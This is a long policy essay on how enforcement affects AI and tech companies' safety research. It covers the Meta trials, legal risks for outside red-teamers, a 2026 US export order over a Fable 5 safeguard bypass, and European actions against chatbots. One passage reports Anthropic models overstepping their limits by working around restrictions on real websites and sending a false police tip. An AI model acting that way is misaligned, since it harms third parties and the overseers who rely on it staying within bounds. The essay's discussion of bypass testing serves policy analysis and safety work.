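In March 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $375 million after a jury found it had misled users about safety. In the same week, a California jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a total of $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her, according to Northeastern University. In August, days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay states up to about $17 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook, for example by limiting teenagers' access at night. *Assessing the Landmark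 Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether those states were right. Meta had insisted it had a long history of protecting young users (*Meta defends its child safety efforts*, Associated Press, 2026).

Internal research was important evidence in these cases, so other companies could conclude that it is safer not to study harm. But Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said the research had seemed to contradict what the company told the public, according to the article Currier quotes. A company that saw this contradiction as the problem could keep studying harm and be more careful about its public statements.

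The law in some states makes the first lesson tempting. Meta argued that thirteen of the states suing it had to show some form of knowledge to win their deception claims. In her June 2026 order, the federal judge pointed to emails that had shared research on problematic use with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the head of Instagram. The emails suggested that the two may have known their public statements were false. An executive who never sees such research is harder to accuse of lying, which may be one reason lawyers took an interest in a presentation meant for executives.

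A company that deliberately avoids finding out whether its product is dangerous may still face civil penalties under Colorado's rule, because the rule covers reckless as well as knowing conduct.

The timing also limits what we can learn from the Meta case about regulatory memory. The lawyers gave their documented advice in 2022 and 2023, before the large penalties over teenagers in 2026, so they were mostly anticipating punishment rather than remembering it. Any effect of the penalties would appear in research that Meta and its competitors plan from now on. OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in studying the effects of their own models, so they could lose the most from a rule that treats such studies mainly as evidence of guilt.

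### Outsiders who test for faults

People outside a company can also find its faults, but they may fear both the company and the government. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets companies sue. Someone who finds a security hole in a website may have broken the law by looking for it.

In 2016, a working group organized by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of security researchers. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92 percent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher warns the company and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. People who had given up security research were probably less likely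 to take the survey.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That reduced the risk of prison but left companies free to sue.

Outside testers of AI models face a similar problem. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it for that help, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that these terms led some researchers to fear they would lose their accounts or face legal action for testing a model or publishing what they found.

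Even a small risk of losing access to a model can be enough to stop testers from looking for faults. Suppose a tester has a 5 percent chance of losing access, which would ruin $20,000 worth of other work. The expected loss is $1,000. The tester may gain nothing from finding a serious fault, even though the public may gain far more than $1,000.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical safe harbor, in which companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith in the public interest, and not to suspend their accounts. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues argued that these programs were underfunded, reached too few kinds of people and weren't independent of the companies. Their evidence is the researchers' own experience, which shows that the fear exists but not how many tests the fear prevented.

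Companies have since invited more outside testing, though often on their own terms. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards to selected testers who could find a general method of defeating a model's safeguards. OpenAI's program, which concerned biological dangers, required participants to keep findings confidential. These programs protect testers the company has chosen while they look for the faults it has asked about. In a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and others again asked for legal protection covering a much wider range of people and faults.

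A crackdown on a developer could make this worse. If a regulator punished Alder because an outsider had published a dangerous answer from its chatbot, Alder might suspend more testers' accounts. Outsiders would then test less, even though no government had threatened them.

### Doctors, lawsuits and admitting mistakes

Fear of lawsuits is a common explanation for doctors' reluctance to admit mistakes. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) examined this explanation in *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* by comparing the United States with Canada, where patients sue doctors much less often. If lawsuits were the main obstacle, Canadian doctors should have been more open.

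In a survey of 2,637 doctors, 98 percent supported telling patients about serious errors, and 58 percent said they had done so at least once. Doctors who thought a lawsuit was likely were no less supportive of disclosure than the others.

The survey measured what doctors said, and nearly everyone supports honesty in principle. It also asked about telling patients, and reporting to a hospital or regulator may carry different risks. Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt that removing legal danger would be enough to get people to report their mistakes. Shame and worry about colleagues' opinions could be just as strong in a country with few lawsuits. Engineers at an AI company might stay silent about a failed test for the same reasons, even if no regulator could use the result.

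### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

Surveys and documents depend on what people are willing to say or write. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) avoided this problem by using satellite measurements, which the polluters didn't control. Under US air quality rules, many monitoring stations take a sample only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance, but satellites also pass over on the other days.

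Satellite data showed that the air near these stations was about 1.6 percent cleaner on days when they took samples. The difference was largest when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement.

The average difference is small, and the study concerns how people behave under observation, not whether they stop looking for problems. But it shows how independent measurement can reveal what official records miss. Some of this measurement at Meta came from outsiders such as Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, whose research on the company's safety features became evidence in the New Mexico trial. Outside testers could do the same for AI models by running unannounced tests on the versions customers use and comparing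 the results with what the developer reported.

### Other reasons for silence

A company may do or share less research for reasons that have nothing to do with enforcement. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What should shrink | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of enforcement | Studies that could prove a violation, especially written ones | After an investigation, a lawsuit or a rival's penalty |
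| Fear of the press | Wide sharing of findings that would make headlines | After a leak, even if no law applies |
| Commercial motives | Publication of anything useful to competitors, and studies that could delay a profitable product | When competition increases |
| Cost cutting | Research of every kind | When budgets fall |

Meta provides some evidence for all of them. According to Sattizahn, it opened Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality app, to phone and computer users to increase engagement, without doing any safety research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a former data scientist told the Oakland jury Meta refused to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on the company's main measures of success. That decision concerned a product rather than a study, but it shows that Meta could know about a safety measure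 and reject it for commercial reasons.

A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that Meta shouldn't publish its research on users because a famous leak had shown how easily people misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). That reason is closer to fear of the press than to fear of government enforcers. It would explain why Meta restricted who could see research, but not why lawyers wanted to remove a passage out of concern that enforcers might use it.

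The two fears are hard to separate at Meta because the leak also led to legal trouble. By the end of 2021, the states and Meta had signed an agreement pausing the deadlines for suing, so the company knew within months of the leak that a lawsuit was possible.

Cost cutting plausibly explains some of the decline in research. In November 2022, the month of the earliest document in the District of Columbia's case, Meta announced that it would lay off about 11,000 people. But cost cutting is unlikely to explain why a lawyer would be asked to review a finished study and a researcher to rewrite it, since both cost money. Budget cuts should also have affected studies of positive outcomes as much as studies of harm.

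Enforcement therefore seems to have caused some of Meta's opacity, since neither budgets nor the press can easily explain the advice in those documents, but how much is unknown. Meta might have skipped research that threatened to delay a product even without the lawsuits, and it might have shared its findings more widely inside the company if there had been no leak.

A change in the law that attracted little publicity would be a better test. Suppose a state made an AI developer's tests for one kind of hazard, such as medical errors, inadmissible as evidence that the developer knew about a fault. Budgets, competitors and journalists would stay the same. If developers then ran more tests for medical errors but no more for other hazards, fear of enforcement had probably been deterring them from testing.

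The count would have to include proposed tests as well as completed ones. Suppose Birch's staff proposed 50 tests in the year before Alder's punishment and 50 in the year after, but the number its lawyers refused rose from 2 to 20. A count of completed tests alone couldn't distinguish those refusals from a lack of time or money. If the staff proposed only 30 tests the following year and the lawyers refused none, the lawyers might seem to have relaxed, but the researchers may have stopped proposing tests they expected the lawyers to refuse.

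## The 2026 US government actions against Anthropic and how AI firms responded

Until June 2026, the US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model, as Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On June 12, it used a law written for exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two models with a few hours' notice. This is the closest event so far to a direct test of what AI developers learn from a crackdown, and some of what Anthropic's rivals did next is on the public record.

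### From the first warnings to the release

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. In the following months, the company withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, from the public and called for the industry to slow down, as Stan recounts in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026). Anthropic said repeatedly that models of this class could hack software better than people can and were too dangerous for general release.

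In May, the government was already running what Fortune (2026) called a kind of ad hoc licensing process for Anthropic's Mythos model alone. Around the start of June, officials threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that organization, a global telecom firm, without needing a threat.

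On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Developers could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before a release, but the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

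The next day, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties.

### The order and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, not only Anthropic's, were a concern.

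At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently been valued by investors at $965 billion and had filed to go public. More than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the order, as Stan reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026), but talks on June 15 ended without a change.

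On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let a list of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to an older model.

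### Two accounts of why the talks failed

Officials say that Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the summary of a Politico account by the IAPP, a privacy association. Several people told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

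Anthropic's side says the company told the government about the release several times in advance and received explicit approval. In this account, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and didn't explain what the threat was. People close to the company say it never refused to fix anything.

The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

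Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so choosing between the two accounts would be rash. In both, however, Anthropic told officials that the finding was minor. The company later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's test. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Officials seem to have taken Anthropic's argument that the finding was minor as a refusal to act.

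Officials also gave two different reasons for the order. Sacks suggested that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the fault, but an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could have ended the ban by improving its filters if Sacks was right, but not if the other official was. The controls ended after 18 days, following a repair, which fits either explanation, so a rival studying the case couldn't tell whether better safeguards would have helped.

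In its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could yet build a model that nobody can trick, and warned that punishing every narrow failure would halt almost all releases. Companies would have little reason to work toward a standard that none of them could meet.

### Why the legal basis was disputed

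The government didn't publish the order or say which law it had used. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This law covers products with both civilian and military uses, and it lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

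Officials have often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell computer chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern specific customers, whereas the order to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Officials said they were worried about cyberattacks.

The block reached people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why this concept fits AI services badly. Export rules assume that something moves from one place to another, but Anthropic's models stay on its servers, and customers use them without possessing them, by sending questions and receiving answers.

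If use alone counts as an export, the Commerce Department could probably halt any American AI service with foreign users. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented and reports that it worried developers and their customers. The controls ended without settling whether use alone counts as an export.

A company relying on the June 2 executive order would have concluded that it needed no license to release a model, but ten days later Anthropic needed one. Critics said the letter amounted to the licensing that the order had ruled out, Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). This gave other developers a reason to trust written policy less, much as the repeal of one energy law made investors doubt another.

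### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. In February, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, which blacklisted it from government purchases. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal to change its contract to allow "all lawful use" of its technology. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

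While some officials worked to remove Anthropic's models from the government, others were trying to give agencies more access to Mythos.

Courts have so far ruled differently on the dispute. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

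Sacks and a White House official denied that this fight was connected to the export controls, and no public document shows a connection, but rivals may still suspect one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, points out that Anthropic, unlike other technology companies, hadn't tried to win Trump's favor or hired a "Trump whisperer". A developer that believes this explains the order would have reason to spend its money on lobbying rather than safety testing.

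The designation may also affect safety more directly. Anthropic lost government business because it set limits on how customers could use its product. Other developers now know that such limits can lose them government business, whatever they think of the June order.

### Punished for candor, or held to its own warnings

Some observers think Anthropic's openness about danger led to the order. Stan writes that no other AI company has had its warnings turned against it "quite so brutally". Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." The policy analyst Adam Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but still considered the order a serious escalation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes both LeCun and Thierer.

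The counterargument is that officials only acted on Anthropic's own claims. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that strong safeguards made Fable 5 different, so a way around those safeguards mattered more than it would have for a model nobody had called dangerous. A policy expert told Fox Business that a government will naturally be tough on a company that leads the conversation about AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern.

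Other developers would draw very different conclusions from these two explanations. Suppose outsiders report a minor fault after one in five launches, and a shutdown would cost Birch $500 million. If officials respond to such reports by shutting down 30 percent of the companies that had warned the public and 10 percent of those that hadn't, a warning costs Birch an extra $20 million per launch on average. Birch could save that money by deleting the warning. If officials instead consider only how quickly a company deals with the report, deleting the warning saves nothing, and Birch should hire people to answer reports at night.

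Some evidence counts against the candor explanation. The order followed a test by Amazon, not anything Anthropic had disclosed, and a company that disclosed less would still have faced Jassy's call. Two weeks later, the government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although OpenAI said the model stayed below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

However, officials treated OpenAI more gently. They sent it a request before its launch, whereas they sent Anthropic an order after a launch. This may have been because OpenAI's public statements had been less alarming, but officials had also had more time to prepare, and they regarded Anthropic's Mythos as the more dangerous model. Two cases are too few to tell which of these explains the difference.

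### What Anthropic changed

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a team to monitor reports of ways to bypass its safeguards around the clock. It also opened a program for outside researchers to submit such reports. This suggests that Anthropic did not blame outside testers for its troubles, since a company that did might have restricted their access.

Anthropic also promised selected agencies earlier and broader access to important new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for tests and help from its staff. It said it would quickly tell officials about serious faults. These promises count as safety investment if the agencies can find a problem in time for Anthropic to fix it before release. But they extend cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier, so they aren't entirely a result of the order.

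The new filter is harder to judge. By Anthropic's account, the reported method led only to routine defensive work, so the filter prevented little harm and annoyed programmers, which would make it overcompliance. By the government's account, it closed a dangerous gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered them extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's account, but Anthropic is also the source for the researchers' verdict.

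Anthropic's most useful response may be a proposed scale for how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

On June 12, Anthropic and the government had no shared standard for deciding whether Amazon's finding was minor. A source told Axios that the order might not have happened if one had existed (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). The scale will make enforcement more predictable only if officials also use it.

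### Anthropic's disclosure in October

After the US government's actions against it, Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing finding that a company afraid of the government might have withheld. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, reported that Anthropic's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

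In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed misconduct by its own models, involving the same government that had shut two of them down four months earlier. This is good evidence that the June order didn't simply silence the company, but it isn't conclusive. The owners of the websites might have discovered the activity anyway, Anthropic has a reputation for frankness to protect, and one disclosure doesn't show what else a company has kept private.

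The police objected only to the delay in disclosure. A developer who saw this would have a reason to report sooner, as gene therapy researchers did once the National Institutes of Health began to pursue late reports.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but may make the tests less realistic, so the company could learn less about how its models behave online, even though it hasn't become more secretive.

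### What OpenAI did two weeks after the order

Among the developers that the June 12 order didn't target, OpenAI's case is the best documented. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 that month. On June 25, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to government-approved partners. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch.

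OpenAI complied the next day. It gave access to about 20 companies, each with the government's approval. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

OpenAI may have given way because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which would be general deterrence, but the timing leaves room for doubt. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI already expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it didn't expect the government to approve each customer, so the biggest change after June 12 was in the government's behavior.

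Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own limits voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). But a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best products might not have felt free to refuse.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about a month on a thousand chips, to search automatically for general ways around its safeguards. It also hired outside testers to look for faults by hand. This work counts as safety investment because it let the company strengthen the model's defenses before launch.

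The total doesn't show whether the order prompted the work. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards, which suggests it started before June 12. But about 2,100 chips could have done all the automated searching in the two weeks after the order. Settling the question would require knowing what OpenAI had planned to spend in May.

OpenAI also did not become noticeably quieter about danger. It disclosed that the new model had found flaws in the software behind two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. It also reported that the model rivaled an earlier version of Mythos on a test of hacking ability, a comparison that a nervous company could easily have left out.

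Altman seems to have drawn some lesson from the episode. After the government talks, he said on CNBC that a developer needs "to be confident in your safety claims". A developer can gain that confidence by testing more or by claiming less, and his remark is consistent with either.

### Checking passports and keeping models in-house

Companies could also respond to the order without making any model safer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. They would add to compliance spending, but they would not stop a model from giving an American a dangerous answer.

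Another option is to keep the strongest models inside the company. Anthropic did this with Mythos before the order because of the danger it saw, so the crackdown can't have caused that decision. Since June, other developers have had a new reason to do the same, because a model without customers draws no customer complaints. Officials can also hardly restrict a model they don't know about. The protection is incomplete, however, because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

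### Requests for formal rules

The clearest change after June 12 was in what executives told reporters. Politico reported in late June that leaders of frontier AI companies considered Trump's case-by-case interventions more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. Constantin (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that the same industry had donated heavily to Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone.

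Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". Baker and Raskolnikov's model predicts this, though the executives may speak well of Biden's rules partly because nobody is about to bring them back.

Some calls for regulation also predate the order. Amodei asked for mandatory testing two days before it, and Anthropic continued that campaign when it later demanded strong rules that apply equally to all developers. OpenAI's request for a "repeatable process" is better evidence of a reaction, because it followed two weeks of improvised restrictions and directly addressed them.

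The executives were also afraid to press the White House for answers, in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to several laboratories said, "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit," according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). If so, the order had a chilling effect on lobbying, not on research. That could still harm safety, because officials who write testing rules need companies to tell them which tests don't work.

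Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the restrictions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". But Fable 5 was back within days, and GPT-5.6 followed the week after. By August 4, the administration had finished its voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks (Gioino, 2026). By then, Senate Democrats were arguing that the government's lack of clarity had pushed American companies toward cheaper Chinese AI.

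Customers abroad may remember the order longer than developers do. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". If foreign customers leave American developers for fear of being cut off, the order will have cost those companies far more than 18 days of sales, and better safeguards wouldn't win the customers back.

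Calls to slow AI development are weaker evidence of regulatory memory than calls for clear rules. Anthropic had called for a slowdown before the order. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which would be a reason to slow down even if no government had punished an AI firm.

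### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, the day of Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

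The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

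Neither account mentions fear of regulators. METR is not a government agency, and a company may guard its information against competitors or journalists as well as officials. Nobody involved has publicly said that the June order influenced OpenAI. An outsider's finding had led to that order, so OpenAI might have wanted tighter control over what outsiders learned, but this is speculation.

The dismissals could reduce safety work even if regulators played no part in them. An OpenAI researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may tell outside evaluators less. If evaluators then find fewer faults, someone comparing the months before and after the June order could easily blame the order.

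### Whether untargeted firms changed course

Lyon and Mayo distinguished between the two lessons firms can draw from a penalty by looking at utilities that the same commission hadn't punished. A similar test here would check whether developers other than Anthropic changed their safety work after June 12. Developers that handled faults well had little reason to change if they thought Anthropic had mishandled one, but all developers had reason to change if they thought the government had become unpredictable.

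Executives' statements to Politico fit the second lesson, but it is much less clear which lesson the companies' actions fit. OpenAI was untargeted for only 13 days before it received restrictions of its own, so its later conduct can't show how an untargeted firm reacts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined the work on a severity scale, but this would make sense under either lesson, since any company might do the same after seeing a damaging dispute about severity.

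Other events in the same months could also explain any change. The June 2 executive order invited every developer to submit models for testing. New models were also much better at hacking than their predecessors, which would have justified more testing even without government action. In late September, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump.

The effect of the June order may become easier to measure with time, but perhaps not much easier. Shimshack and Ward had years of monthly records from more than 200 paper mills and could still estimate the effect of a fine only roughly. The June order has had less than six months to affect about half a dozen frontier developers, and nobody publishes a monthly count of their safety failures.

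## Bans, lawsuits and withheld releases: what changed in consumer AI

Regulators and families have been taking action against consumer AI products since 2023, and some of those cases are old enough to show how the companies responded. It matters whether each response made the product less harmful or only made the company harder to sue.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

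Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was training models on their data, had no legal basis for doing so, and didn't check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. On April 11, it offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet most of them and until September 30 to introduce proper age checks, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement from April 12.

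ChatGPT was back on April 28 (Chan, 2023). OpenAI had explained publicly how it used personal data for training, and had given Europeans a form to object to that use or request deletion. It said that correcting false information about people was "technically impossible" for now (The Next Web, 2023), but it offered to erase the information. It named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training.

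The forms gave people some control over their data, although OpenAI said it had created a training opt-out form in February, before the ban. Naming a legal basis for the training protected only OpenAI, since the training went on as before.

The first age check relied on users telling the truth. New users had to give a date of birth, and existing users had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had a parent's consent (Lewis Silkin, 2023). That September, OpenAI told the Garante it had chosen the company Yoti to check ages, using methods such as a selfie or an identity document. This safeguard was stronger, but OpenAI adopted it only for users in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Children elsewhere faced the same risks, so OpenAI seems to have been responding mainly to the order.

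OpenAI failed to satisfy the Garante on one condition, a public information campaign. It bought space in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, without first agreeing on the content with the regulator. The Garante thought this would reach too few people.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month public information campaign. One violation was that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the leak. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish regulator within three days and said it had assumed the Irish regulator would tell the other authorities.

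The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on March 18, 2026, without considering whether the company had broken the rules. Under EU privacy law, a company with a single European base deals mainly with the regulator of that country. Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland instead of issuing a fine nine months later. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations, and advises AI companies to treat their choice of European base as "a strategic lever for risk management". Following this advice will reduce the number of regulators a developer faces without making its product safer.

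Some evidence suggests that other developers changed their products too. Google told the Irish regulator in May 2023 that it planned to launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU in June. It paused the launch after receiving detailed questions, then released Bard in July with clearer information and different user controls, The Irish Times (2023) reported. The questions are enough to explain the delay. Google may have taken them more seriously because it had just seen Italy ban a competitor, but there is no public evidence of this.

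Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI and other developers wouldn't have set up European offices or published European privacy policies without pressure from regulators. That may be too strong for OpenAI, which says it was already setting up its Irish subsidiary when the leak occurred. The article also notes that Italy's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was still in force in March 2026 because DeepSeek hadn't engaged with the privacy rules. A ban may therefore change little at a company that can do without the market.

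### AI products withheld from Europe

Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe that regulators hadn't banned. In June 2024, Meta postponed plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns, and said it couldn't launch its AI assistant in Europe without that data. The next month, it said it would withhold new models that could handle images as well as text from Europe, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

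Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, and Meta began training its models on Europeans' posts that May. By then, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta had improved its notices and its process for objecting, and had added measures to remove identifying details and filter the models' outputs. These changes probably reduced the risk to people's privacy, although Meta still used the posts of anyone who didn't object. But when Meta released its Llama 4 models, which can process images, in April 2025, the license still didn't let companies based in the EU build on them.

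In August 2024, the Irish regulator asked a court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

Apple's dispute is about competition rather than privacy. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said Europeans wouldn't get it on iPhones or iPads that year. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed EU regulators for rejecting all its proposals, including an 18-month rollout plan. Apple had also blamed the act in June 2024 when it delayed an earlier set of AI features, most of which reached Europe the following spring.

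A question-and-answer page from the European Commission contradicts Apple's account, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), and ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) describes the dispute. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the problem with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). By early November the outlook was reportedly "optimistic", but the assistant still hadn't arrived on European iPhones.

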